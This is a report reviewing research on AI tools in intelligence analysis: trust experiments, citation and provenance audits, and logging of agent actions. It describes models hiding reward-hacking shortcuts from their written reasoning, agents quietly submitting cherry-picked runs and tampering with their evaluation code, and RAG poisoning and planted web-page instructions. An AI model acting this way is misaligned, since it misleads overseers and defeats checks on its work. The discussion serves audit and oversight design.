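The case for simplifying is still strong. CETaS points to evidence from Britain's Covid-19 inquiry that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, struggled to understand key statistics and charts. One of its interviewees warned that detail about an AI tool could lead decision-makers to give it too much weight and ignore other sources. Most participants thought a finished assessment would usually need to state only that AI had been used, because the analyst is responsible for dealing with its limitations.

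CETaS would keep the technical details in annexes for readers who want them, but the exercise suggests that most readers wouldn't ask for them. Analysts should therefore use the confidence statement, which everyone will see, to state the one or two weaknesses most likely to change a decision, and leave the rest for the annex.

### Accreditation and the British response

Some officials in the exercise wanted an authority to approve AI models, so that they wouldn't have to judge the technology themselves. CETaS proposed an accreditation programme with minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and a record of each system's biases and what developers had done about them. Individual agencies would then test whether a system suited a particular problem. The programme would also accredit the agencies' testing processes.

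The second check matters because a classifier that works well on clear pictures of large ports might fail on cloudy pictures of small ones. Approval would also need to expire. CETaS cites research in which 91 per cent of machine learning models became less accurate over time, as new data drifted from their training data. An analyst would therefore want to know which version had passed and when.

It isn't clear how far Britain has acted on these proposals. In the UK Government's *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, published in April 2024, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised to "carefully consider" the findings, but his party lost power that July.

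CETaS had asked the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets British analytical standards, for guidance on how to explain the uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence and when analysts should disclose their use of AI. In March 2025, the UK Government published guidance on uncertainty and, on the same day, the *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025). Neither mentions AI. The standards do tell analysts to record any methods or techniques they use and allow them to mention these in the finished product. An analyst could reasonably apply that rule to an AI tool, but the rule doesn't specify what to record about one.

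Other parts of government have been more explicit about AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) includes guidance on AI assurance, but it covers the ministry's own systems, not intelligence assessment across government. The UK Government has also issued an AI playbook for the public sector in general. Neither document sets up the accreditation programme that CETaS proposed. British agencies may have classified rules that do more, so the lack of a public programme is only weak evidence that they haven't acted.

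## Experiments on whether source and processing records change reliance

To test whether a record changes reliance, researchers give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups do. This is more direct than asking people to recall losing trust in a tool, because they can't know whether a better record would have changed their minds.

Source and processing records can make reliance on AI output more accurate without making it more frequent. Suppose an analyst receives 100 AI-generated assessments, of which 80 are right. Without a record, the analyst accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, for a total of 80 acceptances, 16 of them mistaken. With a record, the analyst accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The total is still 80, but only 8 are mistaken. To detect this improvement, researchers have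 to know which assessments are wrong and count those acceptances separately. Most experiments with intelligence staff have measured something easier, such as trust or the quality of the finished work.

### Two versions of a reporting assistant

The closest test of sourcing information is in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built two versions of READIT, a reporting assistant that groups news reports by topic and summarises them. They designed a fuller version to score well on MAST, the scorecard based on ICD 203, and a plain version to score badly. They then randomly assigned 23 intelligence analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security, 11 to the fuller version and 12 to the plain one.

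Each analyst had about an hour to find an unnoticed terrorist threat in a collection of fictional news reports and write 250 words about it. Some reports misleadingly pointed to other plausible causes. To make the task feel risky, the researchers told analysts that the last person in the job had failed and been demoted. Four researchers then scored each analyst's answer against the correct one.

Both versions showed summaries, but only the fuller one let analysts open the original documents. It also had a datasheet on the models, their training data, possible biases and test results. Other additions, such as a chart of topic clusters and more ways to filter the results, had little to do with lineage.

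| Measure | Fuller version | Plain version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard total (9 to 36) | 27.8 | 19.9 | 0.002 |
| Credibility of the results (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 4.44 | 0.033 |
| General trust (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 4.42 | 0.119 |
| Trust based on the system's purpose (1 to 7) | 4.09 | 2.77 | 0.013 |
| Trust based on its process (1 to 7) | 4.76 | 4.48 | 0.669 |
| Perceived risk (1 to 5) | 2.55 | 3.33 | 0.05 |
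| Score for the analyst's report | 2.82 | 3.33 | 0.505 |

Analysts found the fuller version more credible and less risky, but reports written with it scored slightly lower on average. The experiment had so few analysts that it could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from 2.1 points in favour of the plain version to 1.1 points in favour of the fuller one.

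The results on attitudes are also weaker than they look, because the researchers compared eight measures of trust, credibility, risk and benefit, and none of the differences would be statistically significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons. It is also a little odd that trust based on its process hardly differed between the groups, even though the fuller version explained its processing at length. The largest difference was in trust based on its purpose, meaning why someone built it.

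The extra features may even have hindered the analysts. Salehi and colleagues suspect that some misread the cluster chart, in which a large bubble meant that a topic was normal. An analyst trying to uncover a plot needs the abnormal topics, but might assume that the largest bubble is the most important. Six of the 11 analysts with the fuller version had never used a clustering tool, compared with four of the 12 in the other group.

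The READIT experiment tested several features together, only some of which provided data lineage. It also couldn't measure calibrated trust, because READIT doesn't recommend an answer that an analyst can accept or reject. The researchers improved the AI's output by hand before the experiment, so the analysts probably had fewer machine errors to catch than they would at work.

In *PADTHAI-MM*, a paper on the method they used to design READIT, the same team (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) later looked for features whose scorecard ratings went with higher trust among the same 23 analysts. The strongest link was with the "About" tab, which describes the platform and its technology. When ratings of the scorecard items tied to that tab were one standard deviation higher, trust based on purpose was 0.68 points higher. The "Documents" tab, which describes the source material, had no link strong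 enough to include. This is weak evidence that analysts cared more about the tool than the sources, because it comes from their scorecard answers, not from which tabs they opened.

### Training data and face matching

Salehi and colleagues ran a larger version of the test with 146 airport security officers. The officers used Facewise, a program that compares the photo on a traveller's identity document with a picture taken at the checkpoint. They first decided for themselves whether the two pictures showed the same person, then saw the program's decision. Half used a version with an added page on where the training photographs came from and the race and gender of the people in them. This version also gave a confidence score for each pair and explained how the program reached its decision.

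Officers with the fuller version trusted the program more on one of two questionnaires (4.62 against 4.18 out of 7, p = 0.023). They were right 77 per cent of the time and the others 75 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.097).

The program was right on about 60 per cent of the difficult pairs and more than 95 per cent of the easy ones. There were 40 of each, so on its own it would have scored about 78 per cent, and neither group of officers beat that. To beat it, they would have had to recognise when it was wrong and they were right.

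Information about training data may not help an officer much in spotting a mistaken match, because it is the same for every pair of pictures. An officer could use it to be careful with travellers from a group that the training photographs barely covered, but not to tell which match within a group is wrong. A datasheet on the ship classifier would have the same limitation.

### Explanations that analysts could choose

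The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, published two experiments on how much technical detail to show. The first, *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), recruited 75 analysts with a background in satellite imagery, of whom 47 finished. They counted the four-door sedans in four blurry images, with help from what they believed was an AI system.

One group saw a single suggested count. The other saw a table of statistics for six models, including two measures of how well each model fitted its data, and had to decide which model's count to prefer. The suggested counts were random numbers scattered around the right answer, and none of the material came from a real AI system. Using random numbers let Hood measure reliance by how close an analyst's count came to the suggestion.

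Analysts with the table were off by 3.9 on average, compared with 6.1 for those with the single count (p = 0.03). But their answers were no closer to the AI's suggestions than the other group's. Hood infers that they did better by working harder, not by relying more on the AI.

The table may have encouraged this by showing that the models disagreed. In the sample that analysts saw beforehand, the six models' counts ranged from 4 to 26, and anyone who noticed might well have counted the cars again. No group saw the six counts without the statistics, so the experiment can't show which part of the table helped.

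In the second experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors at NGA counted mistakes in written documents. Half could choose between the simple and the detailed display, and 68 per cent of them chose the simple one. Among participants given no choice, those with the detailed display were more accurate, but among those who chose, accuracy was about the same with either display.

That suggests an agency could let analysts decide how much detail to see. However, 89 per cent of the people with a choice finished the task, compared with 45 per cent of those without one. Those who finished without a choice may have been unusually patient or interested, so the two groups of finishers may not be comparable.

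Analysts' ratings of their own reliance are harder to use. In the detailed results for both experiments, people with the simple display reported more reliance on the AI, but the monograph's summary of findings has them reporting less. For the second experiment, Hood also gives the same averages, 3.30 and 3.90, for mistakes and self-rated reliance, so at least one pair is probably wrong.

These experiments tested details of the technique rather than data lineage. No participant learned when a satellite took the picture or how software had processed it. But the results show that technical detail can change how carefully people work without changing how much they follow the AI.

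### A German test under time pressure

Soldiers did much better with AI in an experiment at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, reported in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025). The 29 soldiers, mostly students on an intelligence master's programme, had 30 minutes to answer a commander's questions about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. They worked from 50 news articles that all contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". About a third of the articles were useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing and a third were irrelevant.

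Fourteen soldiers used deepCOM, a tool whose AI search answers questions and shows the source passages. It also summarises articles and labels the names of people, places and organisations. The other 15 soldiers had a keyword search and the opening words of each paragraph. Everyone had to cite at least one source per answer.

Seven experienced military analysts answered the same questions without a time limit, and the researchers scored the soldiers against the analysts' answers. The deepCOM group averaged 18.2 points and the keyword group 11.5 (p = 0.007), a gap of slightly more than one standard deviation. The deepCOM group's probability estimates were also closer to the analysts' (p = 0.047), but the tool didn't make the soldiers more confident in the sources behind their judgements.

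Both groups could read the original articles, so the source passages should not get all the credit for the improvement. The deepCOM group's main advantage may have been finding the right passage faster. The benefit was clearest for short factual questions, such as who controlled the area. Nitzl and colleagues found no significant difference for questions that needed a longer argument.

The 2024 preprint of the same experiment, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues), describes two trick questions. The first was which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack. None had, but the AI search gave a wrong answer. The second was about signs of a conventional explosion without any release of gas, and the search again returned an answer when there was none. The tool always picks the passage most likely to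 answer the question, even if none answers it.

A passage shown beside a wrong answer can be genuine and still not support it. A soldier might notice this by reading the passage, but could also feel reassured just by seeing that one was there. The scores don't distinguish soldiers who read the passages from those who didn't, so the experiment can't show whether having the passages helped anyone reject a wrong answer.

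There is better evidence that people respond to mistakes they can see. Three soldiers said they had planned to use the name labels to find relevant articles, but gave up because the software labelled people as places. The labels appeared in colour on the text, so the soldiers could see the errors without opening anything. A translation program could similarly show the original verb beside its English version, although that would help only readers who know the original language.

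### The presence of a record

A record can raise trust before anyone uses it. Cohen and colleagues showed 43 members of the public a narrated demonstration of an early design for READIT, with 26 seeing a plain version and 17 a fuller one. People who saw the fuller version trusted the tool more and rated it higher on eight of the nine scorecard criteria. They couldn't try the tool to open a source or compare a summary with an original, so their trust came from learning that these features existed.

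In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 paid participants, recruited through the website Prolific, to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers came with no citations, one or five. The citations were either relevant to the answer or random ones taken from other people's questions.

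People rated answers with citations higher than answers without them, but rated answers with five citations no higher than answers with one. Ding and colleagues report that random citations also increased trust, though less than relevant ones. The effect was small. A calculation from the published test result shows that the number of citations accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings. The test treats the ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so the result looks more certain than it is.

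The relevant citations weren't lineage either, because ChatGPT wrote each answer first and the researchers then searched Google for related pages. The pages may have supported the answer, but the answer didn't come from them. In the warship case, this would be like writing the assessment, then finding a news article that agrees with it and attaching the article as a source.

The experiment didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it can't show that citations made people trust the chatbot too much. If the chatbot was usually right, slightly more trust might have been appropriate. Still, even citations to unrelated pages could raise trust, which is worrying because they contained no information about whether the answer was right.

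### The content of a record

Useful content should make people accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to testing this, because it reports reliance on correct and incorrect answers separately. The researchers first had people think aloud while using a language model, and found that explanations, sources and inconsistencies within the explanations all affected how much people relied on its answers.

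Explanations written by the model made people rely on it more, including when it was wrong. Clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. This is the pattern in the example of the 100 assessments, where total reliance could stay the same while mistakes fell by half.

For the warship, an explanation might be that ships usually refuel before leaving port and that crews lose leave when a departure is close. This would sound just as sensible if the program had mistranslated the intercept. With a link to the recording, a linguist can check the translation against something the language model didn't write.

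Explanations can still help when they contradict themselves, since people relied less on wrong answers if they noticed an inconsistency. For instance, an analyst might see that the model's explanation puts the refuelling on Monday in one sentence and on Wednesday in another. But a wrong answer with a consistent explanation has no such clue, and removing the contradictions without correcting the underlying error could make people easier to mislead.

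These results seem more encouraging than those on random citations, but the two studies measured different things. Ding and colleagues measured how much people trusted answers to their own questions, and some participants probably knew the answers already. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* examined whether the answers people relied on were right or wrong. A citation could plausibly raise trust in general and also help the people who open it to reject a bad answer.

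### The act of checking

In the citation experiment, only 42 per cent of the people who saw citations checked any. Participants checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10 per cent. These figures are generous, because "checking" meant hovering the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, which someone could do without reading the page.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked. They may have checked those answers because they already doubted them, as Ding and colleagues expected on the theory that people don't monitor what they already trust. Checking may also have reduced trust, perhaps because people discovered bad citations. The experimenters assigned the citations at random but let participants decide what to check, so the data can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

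One comparison hints that checking removes the unearned benefit of a random citation. People who looked at random citations gave the answers an average rating of 7.55, no better than the 7.73 for answers with no citations. This comparison has the same weakness, since people who chose to look may have been more sceptical from the start.

If doubt prompts people to check, a record will be most useful for mistakes that look suspicious. Analysts who checked only what looked doubtful might never notice that the two press articles share a source, whereas checking one citation in ten at random would catch any particular faulty citation 10 per cent of the time.

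### Time pressure and trained analysts

The experiments give only a rough idea of how much time checking takes. Airport officers with the fuller version of Facewise took 13.3 seconds per pair instead of 11.3, about 18 per cent longer, without a clear gain in accuracy. For READIT, Cohen and colleagues report that analysts with the fuller version needed about ten more minutes on average, which would take up half of the warship analyst's twenty minutes. The earlier paper on the same analysts found no significant difference in response time, so the added time could be smaller.

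The German soldiers had 36 seconds per article if they looked at all 50. The experts had no deadline and spent an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes on the task. On a three-point scale, the experts rated their confidence at 2.38, and the soldiers rated theirs at 2.02. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that the soldiers knew there were sources they hadn't had time to examine. That would be a good reason for lower confidence, and a record listing the unread articles might make their confidence ratings more precise.

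Results from the public may not apply fully to analysts, who learn to question sources and may have to defend a judgement to a commander. People asking a chatbot about whatever interests them lose little if the answer is wrong. But the military analysts who tried SmartBook also checked less as they got used to it, so training doesn't always keep people checking.

READIT allows a limited comparison between the public and analysts, because the same team tested similar designs on both. Members of the public, who only watched a demonstration, trusted the fuller design more. Analysts, who used the tool, also gave the fuller version higher average ratings for trust, although most of those differences weren't statistically significant. This is some reason to think that analysts, too, find a well-documented tool reassuring, but the ratings don't measure how often they would open the documents.

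Two of Hood's other experiments suggest that feeling like an expert may also matter. Online workers, 103 in the first and 157 in the second, decided which invented films a studio should make, with advice from an AI system. Hood made some of them feel knowledgeable by giving them useful tips before a quiz, and others feel ignorant by giving them irrelevant ones. When the advice switched between words and percentages after the practice round, the people who felt ignorant followed it more often, while those who felt knowledgeable were largely unaffected.

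An intelligence analyst can be an expert in one subject and a non-expert in another, with twenty years' experience studying a foreign navy and none with image classifiers. That analyst might question a strange claim about the fleet but accept a confidence score because it looks technical. Findings about non-experts could therefore apply better to the processing steps in a record than to its sources.

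A direct test would give analysts a mixture of right and wrong AI assessments. Some analysts would get each assessment's own source and processing record, some would get a record from a different assessment, and some would get none. Researchers would randomly require part of each group with a record to open it. Comparing analysts who got a mismatched record with those who got none would show how much the presence of a record affects reliance, and comparing matching with mismatched records would show the effect of the record's content. Analysts usually check a record after they have begun to doubt the assessment, so requiring some of them to open it would separate the effect of checking from the effect of that doubt.

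Such a test would need more analysts than most of these experiments had. Suppose each analyst judged one wrong assessment, and a good record cut the share who accepted it from 80 to 40 per cent. Researchers would need about 23 analysts in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the share fell only to 65 per cent, they would need about 140 in each group. READIT had 11 in one group and 12 in the other.

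## Checks on the accuracy of records that AI systems produce

An analyst who is reassured by an incorrect lineage record is worse off than one who never checked it. Many AI systems write part of the record themselves by attaching citations to their sentences and describing the steps they took. Both the citations and the descriptions can be wrong even when they are fluently written. Researchers have audited such records in AI search tools and in agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a search engine to complete tasks with many steps.

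A citation can have four faults, and an analyst needs a different check for each.

| Fault | In the warship assessment | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist. | The assessment cites a numbered notice from the port authority, which never issued one. | Trying to open the notice |
| The source exists but doesn't support the claim. | The assessment cites a real article about cancelled leave, but the article concerns another ship. | Reading the article |
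| The source supports the claim, but the system didn't use it. | The model infers the departure from the image alone, then adds a news article that agrees. | A log of what the model received before it wrote |
| The source is unreliable or copied. | Both articles repeat the dockworker's post, which may be a rumour. | Tracing where the source got its information |

### Sources that do not exist

Invented sources are the easiest fault to count, because software can try to open every link. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links that ten AI systems gave when answering research questions in English and Chinese. When a link failed to open, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A saved copy showed that the page had once existed, so they counted a link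 as invented only if the archive had no copy.

| System | Addresses checked | Failed to open | Counted as invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

These systems are all older than the best ones of late 2026, so the pattern matters more than the exact rates. The two deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, together invented 10.7 per cent of the addresses they cited, compared with 4.8 per cent for the eight simpler search systems. The system with the most citations per question also had the highest share of invented ones, so a long list of sources does not show that a system cited them carefully.

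Rao and colleagues' claim that their figures are a lower bound is doubtful, because the archive has never copied some real pages, and the method counts those as invented once they go offline.

This fault is also the easiest to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers, the share of links that failed to open fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20 per cent of links, often because sites blocked automated visits. It tests only whether a page opens, so a model could pass by replacing an invented address with that of a real but irrelevant page.

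Automatic audits also make mistakes. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced to a source. After a reader asked about the figure, a recheck found that it was wrong. The software had dropped spaces when it read the PDFs, which broke real identifiers, and had counted fragments of tables as references. An agency that checks endnotes automatically should therefore have a person review a sample of the failures before attributing them to the model.

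### Sources that do not support the claim

A person or a program has to read a source to check whether it supports a sentence. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited AI search engines and deep research agents, and found that the agents' citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent. The agents' own sources did not support many of their statements, including 74.6 per cent of those from YouChat's agent and 97.5 per cent of those from Perplexity's. Some systems also listed links that they never cited in the text, which made their answers look better supported than they were.

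A claim can be true even if its citation is wrong. In *ReportBench* (2025), a test in which agents write academic surveys, OpenAI's deep research agent described work by a researcher named Kulkarni, who had published a paper on that subject, but the report's references didn't include it. A reader who checked them would not have found the paper and might have rejected a true statement.

### Misattributed numbers

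In a more deceptive version of this fault, the number that the report cites does appear in the source but describes something else. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) looked for such numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Their material came from Into the Unknown (Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which nine agents each tried to write follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. The agents ran their own experiments, and their files were released with the benchmark, so readers can compare the numbers in a paper with the results behind them.

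An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 21 of the 135 papers for research integrity. "Fabrication", the word commentators tend to use for such failures, doesn't describe the judge's detailed verdicts well. The paper didn't match the code in 52 per cent of the relevant checks, and the judge couldn't trace a number in 38 per cent. It found results typed directly into the code in only 1 per cent. In a typical case, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training but the logs showed 320.

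Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand.

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the result that the paper describes | 158 |
| In the agent's files, but for a different experiment, measure or run | 47 |
| Not in the agent's files | 6 |
| A setting or a reading error, and so not a result | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values in the wrong place. That share is 81 per cent after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample. The researchers couldn't show that the agents had invented any of the other six, because some came from earlier literature and the agents may have calculated others without saving them.

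The misattributed numbers included a score of 0.9992 that one paper reported for its new method but that belonged to the older method used for comparison. Another paper reported a standard deviation of 0.045 as an average error. A third gave a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match was a line recording that a program had taken 1.57 seconds.

A search for the number would have found all three, because an agent's files can contain thousands of numbers and many will match by chance. If the files held 2,000 numbers scattered at random over 1,000 possible values, a made-up value would match at least one of them about 86 per cent of the time. The rate was similar in the real files, where 88 per cent of reported numbers still matched something after the researchers changed them slightly to make them certainly wrong. Simple matching also accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers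 in the hand-labelled samples. Under Bayes' rule, a match that is nearly as likely for a wrong number as for a right one multiplies the odds that the number is right by only about 1.1.

The researchers therefore built a checker with two further tests. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around the matching value in the files. It then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if its best match shares more relevant words with the paper's text than any of the other numbers' matches do. For example, one paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749, and the files had a matching value labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits`, so the checker certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, but the closest match was a configuration setting and the checker did not certify the number.

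The checker certified 85 of the hand-labelled numbers, and 78 of those (92 per cent) were traceable. But in the papers that the researchers had set aside for the final test, it certified only 23 per cent of the numbers, and 57 per cent of the uncertified ones were also traceable. The lack of a certificate is therefore a reason for a person to check a number, but not evidence that the number is wrong.

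The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence the human labellers saw. It recognised 95 per cent of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Among the numbers not used to tune the methods, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were traceable, so an agency could reasonably run both.

Across 99 papers, the checker certified 76 per cent of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63 per cent from another OpenAI agent, but only 8 to 17 per cent from each of the other seven agents. The AI judge had rated one of those seven, Opus 5.5, almost as highly as the second OpenAI agent. The judge ran only two or three checks on numbers per paper, mostly on headline results. An analyst could make the same mistake by verifying the main figure in an assessment and assuming that the rest are equally sound.

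The study covers one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences, and both labellers belonged to the research team. Pass rates also depend on the judge. A second AI judge passed 12 of 30 papers, while the first had passed 6. But the basic problem would also arise in intelligence work. If the warship assessment gave the classifier's score as 0.9, an analyst might find 0.9 in the record and accept it, even though it was the score for the ship at the next berth.

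### A model's account and a system's log

If the model judged from the image alone and added a news article afterwards, an analyst who reads the article won't find the problem, because the article is real and supports the judgment. The analyst needs to know what happened before the model wrote the sentence.

A model can give its own account, in its citations, in an explanation or in the reasoning that it writes out before answering. The software around the model can also keep a log. That software passes the model's requests to a search engine or a file store and returns the results, so it can record each event as it occurs. Suppose an agent had gathered the warship material itself and cited both news articles. Its log might look like this:

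```
14:02:11  search  ship's name              4 results
14:02:15  open    image label
14:02:17  open    translated intercept
14:02:21  open    news article A
14:02:58  write   assessment
```

The agent never opened article B and received at most the headline and the few words that the search returned. Yet if an analyst asked, the model might well reply that it had compared the two articles. The lack of a log entry for article B is strong evidence that the model didn't read it during the task, but an entry, such as the one for article A, establishes only that the text reached the model.

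A model's account of what it did is weaker evidence than a software log because the account is more output from the same model. The software adds a line to the log when a file opens, but the model can generate a sentence about opening a file because its training made that sentence likely, even if it never opened the file.

Training can widen this gap. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts (ways of earning a good score without doing the task as intended) became 61 per cent rarer, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

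If those signs are a fair measure, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts mentioned and thought the model was improving. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning made such mentions rarer. This was a small run, separate from any model Google released, and even at the end the model mentioned most of its shortcuts. Analysts can therefore find problems by reading a model's reasoning, but not finding any is poor evidence that there are none.

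Logs have already provided details missing from some agents' reports. In Owen's InnovationEval (2026), which Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise, agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, but the transcripts of their work showed it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also cite evidence from Atinafu and Cohen (2026) that agents given the opportunity tamper with the code that evaluates them. An agency should therefore store the log where the agent can't edit it.

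### Sources made to mislead

A log can be accurate even when a source it lists is unreliable, such as a propaganda site that the model opened. Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat claims from such sites, and most of their figures concern Russia.

Sadeghi and Blachez's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports an audit in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study by the British think tank Demos of claims from one Russian outlet under EU sanctions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looks at topics that mainstream news barely covers. The largest study, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*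 (2026), collected nearly 90,000 answers to 6,000 questions generated automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine.

| Study | Systems | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Ten AI tools | 33% |
| Demos, in InternetUA | Five models | About 17%, while 52% rebutted them |
| GDI | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | 70% and 71% |
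| Greene and Shapiro | Five models | Under 10% |

Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier work overstated the problem because it used too few questions. Ridl, an online journal on Russian affairs, adds that NewsGuard hasn't fully disclosed its method. By contrast, European academics who found a lower rate published their method in detail and ran each prompt four times on each model because answers vary.

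The highest and lowest figures can both be right if chatbots repeat propaganda more often on topics with little coverage. For example, if one question in ten concerned such a topic, and chatbots repeated propaganda in 70 per cent of those answers and 3 per cent of the others, the overall rate would be just under 10 per cent. Greene and Shapiro's estimate is better for general questions about Ukraine. But intelligence analysts often work on subjects with little coverage, such as leave for one ship's crew in one port. GDI's result is more relevant to those subjects, though it is less certain because it comes from 128 contested answers per model. None of these studies tested an intelligence agency's own tools.

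A test by Reporters Without Borders, reported in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), found that most chatbots give users access to content from sanctioned Russian outlets. An analyst may have a good reason to read such content, and GDI accepts that citing it need not be a problem if the system names the source clearly and gives context. According to Demos, however, 31 per cent of answers used the sanctioned outlet's narratives without attributing them.

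Adversaries can also plant material for AI systems to find. Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for placing false stories on respectable-looking sites so that chatbots that search the web will treat them as reliable. A web page can also contain text meant for the software instead of the reader, such as an instruction to disregard other reports. To find such text later, an analyst needs an exact copy of the page as the model received it, because the page's owner can change the page afterwards.

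GDI suggests that a regularly updated list of known hostile sites might keep them out of AI answers. For intelligence work, the log should at least record what the list blocked, because it is sometimes useful to know what an adversary wants people to believe. Without that record, the list would be another filter that drops items without the analyst's knowledge, like the one that dropped the repair notice.

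### What a signature on a file can prove

Content Credentials protect a file's history with a digital signature. A camera or program computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes even a single pixel, the fingerprint no longer matches. An editing program that supports the system can add its own signed entry, such as "cropped" or "brightened".

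A valid credential is therefore good evidence of which key signed the file, which edits the signing software recorded, and whether anyone has altered the file since, but it is not good evidence that the content is true. Suppose the dockworker posts a signed photograph of a barge beside the warship. The credential may show that the photograph came unedited from a particular phone, but the barge could be collecting waste water. The navy could also have put the barge there to be photographed, or the dockworker could have photographed an old picture on a screen.

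Missing credentials prove little, since many cameras never create them and some websites remove them from uploaded files. Signatures would be more useful inside an agency. If the satellite operator signed each image and the classifier signed each label, an analyst could tell whether anyone had later changed the image or the label.

### Automatic logging for AI agents

Software that runs agents can already save every search, file and result. *Into the Unknown* released every agent's working files and, for some agents, the full record of their interactions. But *Autonomous research agents* (2026), a survey that Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite, found that developers of AI-scientist systems seldom release the traces and intermediate outputs needed to check a result.

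With a log of actions, the analyst also has to work out which action supports which sentence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a research agent should link each key claim to specific evidence, record how that evidence bears on the claim, and keep contradictory evidence visible. The PROV standard can represent the files and the steps, but the paper argues that agents need these claim-level links as well. For the warship, such a record would link "will probably leave port" to the refuelling label as supporting evidence and to the repair notice as evidence against.

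No such system for agents has been well tested yet. Yin and colleagues (2026) proposed a format in which scientific agents would record events claim by claim, and a program to compare a paper's numbers with the logs. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, Yin's group described the program but didn't build it. The checker in *Beyond fabrication* works on files that agents already produce, but it checks only numbers, and only when the result files have descriptive labels.

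Alfaqeeh and colleagues also recommend the simpler step of having software insert numbers into a report directly from the result files, so that the agent never retypes them. They expect this to remove most of the misattribution they saw. An agency could insert a classifier's score, a picture's date or the time of an intercept in the same way, but not a judgement such as "the ship is preparing to leave", which doesn't appear in any file.

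People can't make up for this by checking everything. In the audit by Rao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent cited an average of 113 web addresses per question. An analyst would need about 57 minutes to open them all at 30 seconds each, nearly three times as long as the warship analyst has.

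## Data quality against choice of technique

An analyst with twenty minutes and an accurate record of the warship assessment still has to decide whether to check the data first, for instance by tracing the two press reports, or the technique, for instance by having a second program translate the intercept. The better choice depends on which affects accuracy more and which the analyst can check before the commander needs an answer. The factors people weigh when they decide to trust a result may be a poor guide to what affects accuracy or what can be checked in time.

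### When the data contain the answer

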